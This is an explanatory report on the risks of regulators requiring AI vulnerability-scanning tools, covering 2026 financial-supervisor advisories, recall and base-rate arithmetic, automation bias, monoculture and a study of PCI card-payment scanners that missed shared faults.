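# Risks when regulators require AI tools as part of safety assurance

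## What a required tool can and cannot show

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough for its use. For software, much of the evidence comes from tools that read code or probe a running system and list the problems they find. A tool requirement is a rule that a company must use a named kind of tool, rather than achieve a particular result. In 2026 regulators began to include AI tools in such rules because language models (AI systems that learn to read and write text and code from large amounts of both) had become fast and capable at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit.

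Requiring an AI tool may not make systems safer. Suppose a rule obliges a maker of payroll software to scan every release with an AI tool, and the latest scan finds no problems. The clean report proves that the company ran the scan. It is also some evidence about the software, but how much depends on what the tool usually misses and on what the company's engineers did, knowing that the scan was coming. The scan probably helped if they reviewed the code as carefully as before. But if they skimmed it, the release may have more flaws than it would have had without the rule, while the company, its customers and the regulator may all feel more confident in it. This is false confidence, which means believing a system is safer than the evidence from a check warrants.

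### Tools, results and the state of the art

In May 2026, India's securities regulator, SEBI, came close to requiring AI tools outright. Its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tells stock exchanges, brokers, mutual funds and other regulated firms to assess their systems with "conventional and suitable AI based Vulnerability Assessment Tools where possible". This is a soft requirement, because "suitable" and "where possible" give firms some discretion and the website of SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha* task force lists the text as an advisory. The European Central Bank was more guarded. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to the chief executives of large euro-area banks, Buch (2026) suggested that AI tools could complement vulnerability scanning "where appropriate", under human oversight and once a bank had thoroughly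 assessed their benefits and risks.

A rule about results leaves the method open. *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces part of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires digital products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this applicable. Part II of the Act's *Annex I* adds a duty to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, again without naming a tool. A large part of the appeal of tool requirements is that anyone can check that a scan took place, whereas nobody can inspect the absence of vulnerabilities. The word "known" may also pull manufacturers towards tools, because a manufacturer that never ran a cheap scanner will struggle to plead ignorance of a flaw it would have found in minutes.

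The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" (roughly, models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale) to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which providers can sign, they will often need methods that are at least state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. An appendix to the Code applies the same standard to elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities so that evaluators do not underestimate them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

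None of these texts names an AI tool. But if most well-run laboratories come to use AI systems as testers, a laboratory that doesn't will have to justify the omission, and the rule will then require the tool in practice. This can happen without a regulator deciding that it should or anyone first showing that the tool works. In that respect, a state-of-the-art rule may be riskier than a rule that names a tool, since naming a tool at least gives people a reason to test it.

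### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real faults that a check finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that point to real faults. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of sound items that the check flags. When faults are rare, a check can have low precision even if its false-alarm rate is low.

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), and 10 of them are vulnerable. A tool with 80% recall flags 8 of the 10. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 50 of the 990 sound functions. Only 8 of the about 58 alarms are real, a precision of about 14%, so engineers must dismiss about six false alarms for every flaw they fix. The rarer the faults, the larger the share of alarms that are false, which is known as the base-rate effect.

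The same tool looks far better in laboratory tests. On a sample that is half vulnerable code and half sound code, 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate give a precision of 94%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns of this distortion. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of automated vulnerability detection, recommends testing on realistic samples in which vulnerable code is scarce and reporting recall at a given false-alarm rate. Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, is misleading when vulnerable code is scarce. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) points out that a model that labels everything secure is 99% accurate when one item in a hundred is vulnerable.

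Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be. In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half the alarms to be real.

A tool with a 5% false-alarm rate will practically always raise at least one alarm when it scans a thousand functions. So a clean report implies that somebody reviewed the alarms and dismissed them, or that the vendor set the tool to raise fewer, which usually lowers recall. Vulnerabilities can also remain after developers fix everything the tool caught. If a program has ten vulnerabilities and the tool has an independent 80% chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all ten is about 11%, and an attacker may need only one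 that it missed.

### When a tool improves assurance

A tool can have good recall and still leave a system worse off, because people change what they do once they have it. A simple test takes this into account. Let

- *h* be the share of faults that people catch without the tool,
- *r* be the share of faults that the tool catches and people then fix,
- *k* be the share of the remaining faults that people still catch.

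Without the tool, the share of faults that slip through is 1 − *h*. With it, a fault slips through only if it escapes the tool-and-fix step and then escapes the people too. Assurance improves only if

(1 − *r*)(1 − *k*) < (1 − *h*).

Of the ten vulnerable functions, engineers working alone find seven, so *h* is 0.7. When the tool flags eight, the engineers fix six of those and wrongly dismiss two as false alarms, so *r* is 0.6. Four flaws remain, two that the tool never flagged and two that the engineers dismissed. Whether the engineers do better with the tool than without it depends on how many of those four they still find and fix.

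| | Remaining flaws people catch | Flaws left in the release | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| With the tool, *k* = 0.7 | 2.8 of 4 | 1.2 of 10 | 12% |
| With the tool, *k* = 0.25 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| With the tool, *k* = 0.2 | 0.8 of 4 | 3.2 of 10 | 32% |

If the engineers find the same share of the remaining flaws as they did of the whole set, the tool cuts the miss rate by more than half. At *k* = 0.25 the gain is gone, and below that the company would have done better without the tool. In general, the break-even point is *k* = (*h* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). When *r* is larger than *h*, there is no such point, and the company does better with the tool even if nobody looks for other flaws. Recall alone does not determine *r*, which also depends on whether true alarms lead to fixes. The tool in the example finds 80% of the flaws, more than the engineers' 70%,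 but the company can still do worse with it because a quarter of the true alarms led to no fix.

The closest published work to this test is about reading X-rays. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models a specialist who looks for breast cancer with the help of a program that marks suspicious areas. The specialist has one probability of missing a cancer when the program has marked it and another when it has not, and both vary with the difficulty of the case. Specialists sometimes dismiss a cancer that the program has correctly marked, and no improvement in the program can bring the overall miss rate below the rate at which they dismiss marked cancers.

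Their model also shows that improving a program's average performance can do little to reduce missed cancers. In a calculation with invented but realistic figures, nine cases in ten were easy, and the reader and program together missed 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the program's misses on easy cases by 90% reduced that to 18.7%, because readers did almost as well on those cases without a correct mark from the program as with one. The same cut on the rare difficult cases reduced it to 17.1%. When a vendor advertises a large gain in recall, the gain may come entirely from faults that people would have caught anyway.

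A reliable estimate of *h* requires measuring people who work without the tool on comparable material. Counting how often people found the fault when the tool failed may give a different figure because, as Strigini and colleagues note, a person who has received wrong advice may not perform like a person who has received none. Once a requirement has covered a whole industry for some years, there may be no people left who work without the tool.

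The test is limited because it counts every fault as equal and ignores the cost of the work. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) observe in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that a tool can reduce errors overall and still increase total harm if the errors it adds occur in more serious cases. It can also move risk from one group of patients to another.

### What pushes *k* and *r* down

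Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output, or its lack of an alert, even when one's own judgement would have been better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has led people both to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system failed to flag, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The overlooked problems lower *k*. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and a clean scan is advice of that kind. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose software gave no alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no such software.

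Alberdi and colleagues think laziness is too simple an explanation for this. People who have used a sensitive tool for a while learn, correctly, that no alarm usually means no fault, so they search less where there is no alarm. They may also demand stronger evidence before acting on their own suspicions, because the organisation can only handle so many investigations and the tool already prompts plenty. Both habits are reasonable on average, but they let through faults that the same person would have caught unaided. In Alberdi and colleagues' mammography research, the effect appeared even among readers who said they distrusted the tool. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a review which found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. The paper also points out that a record that a human accepted the work does not establish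 that the work is correct. A requirement for "human oversight" adds a signature but may leave *k* unchanged.

False confidence affects *k* through decisions made higher up in the organisation. A manager who takes a clean scan as proof of security has good reason to shorten the manual review or cancel an outside test. The engineers may be as alert as before but have less time to review.

*k* can also fall with no loss of effort, if the tool and the engineers make correlated errors. This means that they err on the same cases more often than independence would predict, which happens when some faults are hard for everybody. Suppose the six flaws that the tool helped to fix were all among the seven that the engineers would have found alone. Then the engineers can find only one of the remaining four, so *k* is 0.25 and the tool has added nothing. Shared blind spots alone cannot make the result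 worse than that, since the engineers still find everything they would have found before. The result drops below the no-tool level only if people also look less or lose time to the tool. A regulator that can keep the human review as thorough as it was has therefore removed most of the danger within a single company, though it may have added little safety.

The break-even test describes one system at a time, so it does not capture the risk of monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same tool, or on tools built alike, and fail together. If every bank scans with the same model, the flaws that model misses remain in every bank, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, warned in July 2026 about the concentration of leading AI providers outside the EU. Its stated concern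 was strategic dependency more than tools missing the same flaws, but the same concentration produces both.

Ignored alarms lower *r*. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerability scanners, cites industry experience that developers stop trusting tools when false-positive rates exceed roughly 30%. If that rate is the share of alarms that are false, which is what developers see, the tool in the example far exceeds it at 86%. The paper treats the threshold as a usability matter and argues that for security, a tool with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate protects more code than one with 25% recall and a 5% rate. That holds only while people act on the alarms. On the thousand functions, the high-recall tool flags nine real flaws among roughly 300 false ones. If the engineers fix fewer than about 28% of its true findings, they would fix more flaws with the other tool, assuming they fix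 every real flaw it finds. Alberdi and colleagues describe this effect within a single image, where a correct mark loses credibility when it is surrounded by obviously wrong ones. Sorting false alarms also takes time and attention away from everything the tool did not flag, so a noisy tool can lower *k* too.

Some of this may be fixable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people over-relied on an AI less when asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations from the AI, which many rules on AI call for, can increase over-reliance, and help mainly when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Alberdi and colleagues caution that deciding first and consulting the tool afterwards takes longer, and that the added time pressure could undo the benefit. *Trusting the Tool* applies these ideas to a language model that audits code using a conventional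 scanner, and examines whether the model relies too heavily on the scanner's assurances. The test could therefore use a machine in place of people, and *k* would then measure how well one machine searches after another has reported nothing.

### Where the evidence comes from

Rules that name AI tools are too recent to have produced data on *r* and *k*. Most of the evidence comes from older practices in which a law, contract, payment or custom led people to use a tool, and it applies only partly to AI mandates. The section begins with the financial supervisors' texts of 2026, which come closest to requiring AI scanning. Online shops that take cards have long had to pass security scans, and their experience gives some evidence of what happens when passing becomes the goal. The recall and precision figures that set a ceiling on *r* come from static analysis, the automated inspection of code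 without running it, and from published tests of language models.

In mammography, researchers have compared readers with and without the tool, which is the comparison needed for *h*. Experiments on whether separate checkers miss the same faults are relevant to how far *k* can fall among people who are trying hard. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to one security product crashed computers around the world, is a real-world example of monoculture. Aviation regulators ask for evidence that a tool is reliable before its output may replace another check. The last case is AI that tests and audits other AI, where the tool, the reviewer and the system under test may all be language models built in much the same way.

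## Financial supervisors and AI vulnerability scanning in 2026

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale because it was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity*, a client alert from the law firm Skadden (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues), reports that more than 40 large technology firms got early access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI also restricted its own cyber model.

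AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks increased sharply. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average, and the newest ones could complete all of it, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

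Financial supervisors reacted within weeks, mainly out of concern about attackers. India's finance ministry met the central bank and the heads of banks on 23 April (Finsec Law Advisors, *SEBI Advisory on AI-Driven Vulnerabilities*, 2026), and SEBI issued its circular on 5 May. Supervisors mostly asked for ordinary security work to be done faster. SEBI's suggestion that firms scan with AI appears in brackets in the second of ten instructions. None of the supervisors' texts contains evidence that firms that scan with AI end up with fewer flaws.

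There is still a reasonable argument for it, which the break-even test leaves out. A flaw that an attacker's AI will find next week is more urgent than one that nobody will find for ten years. A bank that runs a similar model on its own software will tend to find the flaws attackers are about to find, even if the model's overall recall is mediocre, so correlated errors help the defender in this one respect. The argument weakens if attackers have a better model than the bank, and fails if the bank cannot repair the flaws in time.

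Fixing vulnerabilities may be harder than finding them. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 97 of an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in open-source software had a confirmed fix by 22 May 2026. So *r*, the share caught and then fixed, was below 2% for that code at the time, however good the model's recall. The share was low partly because Anthropic was disclosing the flaws slowly to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain much of this software. Banks have a similar problem with the resulting patches (repairs to software). In its formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the ESRB expects that a flood of critical patches may force banks either to stay exposed or to cut testing short and risk an outage.

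### How strongly the texts bind

SEBI's circular goes furthest, but commentators disagree about how much it adds to firms' existing duties. SEBI issued it under its general power to protect investors and regulate the market, and told firms to read it alongside the cybersecurity framework that already applied to them. Finsec Law Advisors consider it in substance "a refresher" of existing duties, while IndiaLaw, in *Fortifying the Digital Frontier*, sees "substantive compliance obligations". FireCompass says the circular covers more than 10,000 firms and describes its ten instructions as "more like an operational mandate than guidance", though as a security vendor it has a commercial interest in that reading.

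For the scanning itself, the milder reading looks right, so a broker that had no suitable AI tool can rely on the words "where possible". But SEBI's tenth instruction tells all regulated firms to "prepare a long-term plan for usage of AI in detection" and in automated repair, and to undertake "continuous vulnerability management using AI tools". Neither requirement is qualified by "where possible". A broker that could not use AI scanning this year would therefore still struggle to argue that it needed no plan for it.

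SEBI also warned that AI tools raise concerns about the "reliability of outputs", but its ten instructions contain no test of whether a tool is "suitable", no minimum recall and no advice on what to conclude from a clean scan. In its summary for clients, Finsec lists SEBI's concerns about confidentiality and integrity but leaves out reliability, the concern that bears on false confidence.

The European Central Bank was more careful than that about recommending tools, but firmer about requiring written plans. Buch offered the specific measures in the annex to her letter, including AI scanning, "for consideration". Each large bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October 2026, which its supervisors would discuss with it and monitor. A bank could leave AI scanning out of the plan without breaking any rule. But one of the letter's short-term priorities is to "enhance monitoring, detection and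 AI-enabled defensive capabilities", and the annex entry under that heading covers only the monitoring of logs and network traffic. A bank official who has to write about AI-enabled defence without further guidance on what it means may well include AI scanning in the plan.

The ECB's conditions are better than SEBI's in one respect, because the ECB wants banks to assess a tool's benefits and risks before they deploy it. But each bank decides what the assessment involves, so one bank could buy a scanner after a month of trials and another could buy the same scanner after reading the vendor's brochure. To free up banks' staff, the ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. That may protect *k*, since banks' security teams will have more time to look for what their tools miss, but supervisors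 will have less independent information about the banks during those months.

The European Systemic Risk Board addressed its warning to the financial system at large and named firms' ability to conduct AI-assisted security testing as one of the areas under strain. It did not require firms to scan. The board will consider whether testing frameworks and supervisory expectations should reflect the new models, which could lead to a stronger European requirement.

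On 28 July, Singapore's central bank and banking association set up a taskforce that will run trials to "explore and validate" AI-enabled tools and develop guidance for the industry, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS and ABS establish taskforce to strengthen cyber and technology resilience* (2026). The initiative does not require anyone to use the tools. If the trials measure what the tools miss as well as what they find, and the taskforce publishes the results, other supervisors will have evidence to base a rule on.

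In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order places obligations on federal agencies and offers banks access to tools and voluntary cooperation. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), it gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives and guidance. These would expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools and give agencies and operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". A US requirement to use AI tools would most naturally appear in CISA's Binding Operational Directives, which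 are compulsory for civilian federal agencies.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act require AI scanning?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not require AI scanning, though companies that sell AI scanners have an incentive to claim that it does. The Act requires manufacturers to assess security risks throughout development, test and review their products effectively and regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay, and notify authorities within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting one. Manufacturers can do all of this with human reviewers and conventional tools, and buying an AI scanner would not make a manufacturer compliant if it ignored the findings.

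The claim is even weaker for banks. The Act applies to manufacturers of digital products and takes full effect in December 2027. The ESRB notes that financial firms will have to comply for products they place on the EU market themselves. A bank that only uses other companies' software is not the manufacturer, although its suppliers will have to comply.

The ban on "known exploitable vulnerabilities" may discourage some manufacturers from using the best tools. Suppose a manufacturer runs a powerful scanner a week before launch and finds 400 plausible flaws. It now knows about them, and it may be unable to ship the product lawfully until somebody has worked out which are exploitable. A competitor with a weaker scanner finds 20 and ships on time. A manufacturer that never scans cannot easily plead ignorance either, so the safest choice for the manufacturer may be a reputable tool that finds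 few flaws.

### "Commensurate with known risks"

Law firms describe a less direct way AI scanning could become obligatory. Many security laws demand measures that are "appropriate" or "reasonable", and that standard changes with the threat and with what other companies do. Simon and colleagues expect that once AI-assisted discovery is common, regulators, customers and business partners will ask whether a company's testing is still "commensurate with known risks" and whether it has started to use AI tools on its own software. In their June update, they add that private plaintiffs may cite the availability of AI-enabled defences as evidence of what was reasonable, and that commercial contracts may require companies to make promises about their use of AI tools.

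Potential damages could do more than any advisory to persuade companies to buy AI scanning. California allows consumers to claim between $100 and $750 each when poor security exposes their unencrypted personal data. If a breach affects a million people, claims could total $100 million to $750 million. A company's lawyers will consider an AI scanning subscription cheap by comparison, even if the security team doubts that it will find much.

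These are predictions by lawyers who advise on the subject, in documents that count as advertising under state law, and they cite no case in which a company lost because it lacked an AI scanner. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would give companies a stronger legal reason to buy a tool than to find out how well it works. This is because it is easy to show that a company had no AI tool, but hard to show that its tool was poor or that its engineers relied on it too much.

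A supervisor could ask whether a bank's testing is commensurate with known risks without asking whether it has an AI scanner. The bank could answer with evidence that hired attackers failed to get in, or that its teams now repair critical flaws in two days instead of three weeks. The danger is that supervisors and banks settle for the answer that is easiest to document.

### What would count as proof

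None of the supervisors has specified what a firm should produce to show that it scanned adequately with AI. The simplest evidence is a scan report, which would look much the same whether the tool was good or bad. Online shops that accept card payments have dealt with such reports for years.

India already asks for more than this in its ordinary cyber audits. In April 2026, before SEBI issued its advice on AI, a circular from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE, 2026) set out a two-step procedure for brokers. Those that SEBI classes as "qualified", and smaller ones that offer online or algorithmic trading, had to file an audit report for the half-year to March by 30 June. If the audit found problems, they also had to file a report on corrective action by 30 September. Most other brokers had the same deadlines for an annual audit. If SEBI adds AI scanning to this procedure, a broker would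 have to report what it did about the findings, which would help keep *r* up.

A record of repairs covers only the faults that somebody found. If a broker's scanner finds three flaws and its engineers fix all three, the corrective-action report will show no open findings, however many other flaws the scanner missed. A firm with a better scanner may look worse in its reports because it will have more findings to explain and more of them still open at the deadline. Supervisors who reward short lists of open findings would therefore favor firms whose scanners miss more flaws.

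A supervisor needs a second source of flaws to learn what a scanner misses, because scan reports list only what the scanner found. European authorities already have one in threat-led penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a firm's systems using real attackers' methods. If the specialists exploit ten flaws and the bank's AI scanner had flagged four of them, the scanner's recall on flaws of that kind was about 40%. Ten flaws at one bank are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the same comparison across fifty banks would be informative. A bank could also plant a few known flaws in a copy of its software and see which ones the scanner and the staff catch.

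SEBI has moved part of the way towards measuring results at stock exchanges, depositories and clearing corporations. In August 2026 it announced an IT Resilience Index for them with nine weighted components (The Pioneer, *SEBI to introduce IT Resilience Index for market infrastructure institutions*, 2026). Availability and security have the largest weights, at 20% each. Software will calculate the scores where possible, and the first scores will cover the half-year to 31 March 2027. The index is an improvement on recording only that a scan took place, but if its security component counts completed scans, it will have the same weakness as a scan report. If the total is a simple weighted sum, an exchange could also score zero on security and still reach 80 out of 100.

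### Who can use the strongest models

A rule in favour of AI tools assumes that firms can get good ones, but in 2026 access depended heavily on a firm's location. The ESRB records that access to the restricted models went first mainly to US institutions and then to a few other jurisdictions, none in the EU. Some EU institutions got access later, though not in every member state. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models from all customers, citing US export controls that limited access to US nationals. The withdrawal lasted from 12 June to 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. A week after the models returned, TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) still described euro-area banks as lacking access to equally advanced security tools.

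SEBI named Mythos as its example of an AI vulnerability tool, although a ThePrint headline called it the model "that India cannot access but cannot ignore either". Perhaps SEBI wrote "where possible" for this reason. Without those words in the rule, Indian brokers would still have lacked access to Mythos, so they would have bought whatever AI scanner was available and filed the same report as a Mythos user.

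Cost also puts small firms at a disadvantage. The ESRB points out that licences, specialist staff and dealings with regulators cost a small institution nearly as much as a large one. SEBI's circular covers investment advisers and research analysts as well as stock exchanges. A small advisory firm seems unlikely to run trials of competing models, and will probably buy a scanning service and accept the findings. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry initiatives so that firms can share the use of frontier models, which would clearly help small banks that would otherwise have no access to them.

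Requiring AI scanning would also increase reliance on a few suppliers. Only a handful of companies develop models of this kind, and the ESRB identifies one prominent provider based in the EU, France's Mistral. Different scanning products can use the same model, so two banks may choose different vendors, after a proper tender, and still have the same model examining their code. EU financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB cautions that it may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, and some firms are exempt from it. Supervisors might therefore be unable to tell from the registers how many banks share a model, and perhaps its blind spots.

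Supervisors have paid more attention to banks losing access to a supplier, or being attacked through one, than to errors shared by a supplier's customers. EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks' Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the ECB found outside providers played a part in about a fifth of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks. Missed flaws are harder to count because they cause no incident until someone exploits them.

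The American order raises a similar issue. It sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, which "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", according to the text filed with the Federal Register. Avoiding duplicate work is sensible when two teams would run the same model on the same program. But the clearinghouse might also cancel a second scan with a different tool, which is one of the few ways to discover what the first scan missed. This risk will depend largely on whether the clearinghouse records which tools have scanned a program or only that it has been scanned.

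### After 31 October

The ECB has not yet published its comparison of the banks' action plans. Its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, stated that the ECB was assessing the plans and would share feedback on good practices with the industry. Buch gave much the same account on 7 December, according to EconoTimes. The feedback may matter more than the original letter, because if the ECB lists AI scanning as a good practice, banks will probably treat it as expected, despite the letter's qualifier "where appropriate".

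The ECB's regular supervisory review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). These figures cover IT security in general and do not measure the effect of AI tools, but they suggest that many banks have plenty of known problems to fix. Buch had already told banks in the July letter to deal with open supervisory findings without delay. A bank that is behind on those may gain more from hiring people to fix problems than from a tool that finds more of them.

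SEBI has taken further steps on AI and cybersecurity, but none removes "where possible" from its wording on AI scanning. As of early November, its *Cyber Suraksha* portal listed tutorials on AI threats and a warning about AI agents as a means of attack, but no later advisory on scanning. On 15 November SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, promised guidelines on the use of AI in capital markets, with mandatory disclosures and human supervision of critical decisions, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026). Webindia123's *SEBI extends technology governance and cybersecurity framework to subsidiaries* (2026) reports that SEBI extended its cybersecurity framework to some subsidiaries of exchanges and similar institutions around 1 December.

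No supervisor discussed here has published figures on whether firms that scan with AI find more flaws, fix more of them or suffer fewer breaches. The ECB's analysis is unlikely to fill this gap, because action plans describe what banks intend to do. A useful study would compare firms that adopted AI scanning with similar firms that had not, and would account for the tendency of rich, well-run firms to adopt first. Supervisors' loose wording in 2026 makes such a study possible, since for now some firms will scan with AI and others won't. If a regulator drops "where possible" before the study is done, it will lose the comparison group.

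## Required security scans for online shops that take cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for businesses that store, process or transmit payment-card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, an alliance of the major card brands, including Visa, Mastercard and American Express, publishes it. An online shop covered by the standard usually has to pass a security scan every three months, and only a vendor on the Council's list may carry it out. The vendor uses conventional software, not AI, to probe the shop's server from the internet for weaknesses. The rule is still a useful precedent for a compulsory AI scan because it allows no substitute for the tool and is old enough that researchers have measured what the tool misses.

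### Who must scan, and who may scan them

The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard but does not enforce it. Under its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the card brands and the banks that process merchants' card payments decide who must comply and who must prove it. Most shops therefore scan because their contract with a bank requires it, although a few US states refer to the standard in their laws. A shop that stops sending its bank satisfactory reports can lose the account it needs to take cards.

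What a shop has to prove depends on how many card transactions it handles a year. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, describe the levels that most card brands roughly follow. A shop with more than six million transactions needs an on-site audit by a qualified assessor, and a shop with one to six million may need one. Shops with fewer than one million, which are the vast majority of merchants, fill in a questionnaire about their own security and have to pass the quarterly scan. The researchers found that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest merchant questionnaire, so the bank largely has to take the merchant's word for the rest.

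For most of the standard's other requirements, a company with mature risk management can choose its own method of reaching the stated objective. But the requirement for an approved vendor's scan is "not eligible for the customized approach". This makes it a full tool requirement, and even a shop with excellent security engineers must buy the scan. The rule is much stricter than SEBI's "where possible" wording.

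A scan passes if it finds no weakness scored 4.0 or higher on a common ten-point severity scale and nothing that counts as an automatic failure, such as a default password. A shop that fails must fix the problems and scan again until it passes, according to the Council's answer to *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*.

Vendors have to pass a test too. The Council's *Become an ASV* (Approved Scanning Vendor) describes a test network in which the Council has planted vulnerabilities. An applicant scans the network remotely, reports what it found, and discusses the job with a Council representative by telephone before and after. Approved vendors repeat the test every year. An applicant that fails learns what went wrong and can pay to try again, but after three failures the Council may make it wait or refuse further attempts.

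The card industry is well ahead of SEBI in having such a test, but the result is only a pass or a fail. The Council's *Approved Scanning Vendors* states that approval shows only that a vendor met the requirements, so a merchant cannot tell whether the vendor found nearly all the planted flaws or just enough to pass.

### A test shop with 35 faults

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners independently. They built a working mock online shop with a popular open-source program and planted 35 faults in it. Six concerned how the shop stored or displayed card details and passwords, which a scan from outside cannot check. Such a scan could detect the other 29, and the Council's rules require merchants to fix 26 of those.

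The researchers then ordered scans from six commercial services, as a merchant would. Four were on the Council's list and cost between $250 and $2,995 a year. The other two were not on it, but the researchers had noticed that some website owners use unapproved services. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required and scanned again, until the service issued a certificate. The result was roughly the least secure version of the shop that each service would certify.

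| Scanning service | Faults detected (of 29) | Faults fixed to pass | Faults left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 (approved) | 21 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 (approved) | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (approved) | 17 | 10 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 (not approved) | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 (not approved) | 7 | 3 | 25 |

In most rows, the last two columns add up to 28 instead of 29, apparently because the researchers usually didn't count a firewall check among the remaining faults. The count of fixed faults includes a few that disappeared when the researchers repaired something else.

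Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's scanning infrastructure. A merchant who bought both for a second opinion would have received the same opinion twice, paying $2,995 a year for one and $495 for the other.

The table also shows how far *r*, the share of faults caught and then fixed, can fall below recall. Scanners 1 and 4 detected 59% of the faults, but a merchant who fixed only what they required would have fixed 34%. For example, every service detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which is an automatic failure under the Council's scanning guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required the researchers to close it. Scanner 6 detected that a database administration page still had its default login, which none of the approved services did, but it certified the shop with that login in place.

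The paper is inconsistent about how many services broke the Council's guidelines. The abstract states that none of the six complied fully, but the body states that five broke them. The five seem to be the services that detected a disqualifying fault and certified the shop anyway, which Scanner 2 did not do. If failing to detect such faults also counts as a violation, all six broke the guidelines.

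Even Scanner 2, the best of the scanners, created some pointless work. It flagged a harmless currency-switching feature for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into a web request. The researchers had to rewrite sound code to get their certificate, while two real SQL injection flaws remained in the shop's login pages.

The researchers caution that they tested too few services to compare approved and unapproved ones. The two unapproved services demanded the fewest fixes, which might suggest that the Council's approval test does some good, but one of them, Scanner 6, detected as many faults as the approved Scanner 5.

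### What every scanner missed

All six services missed seven faults. Customers could send their login details over an unencrypted connection, and both the customer and the administrator login pages were open to SQL injection. The shop set no limit on password attempts, accepted passwords of fewer than eight characters and showed visitors its crash reports. It also let customers put code in the "first name" field of their profile, a flaw known as cross-site scripting because the code can then run in somebody else's browser. The Council's rules require merchants to fix all seven.

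If the scanners had missed faults independently of each other, it would have been surprising for even one fault to escape them all. There were five separate scan engines, counting Scanners 1 and 4 as one, and they missed 8, 13, 12, 13 and 22 of the 29 faults. With independent misses at those rates, the expected number of faults to escape all five is

29 × 8/29 × 13/29 × 12/29 × 13/29 × 22/29 ≈ 0.5.

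The actual number was 14 times as high. If we treat each fault as a separate draw, the probability of seven or more shared misses is less than one in a million.

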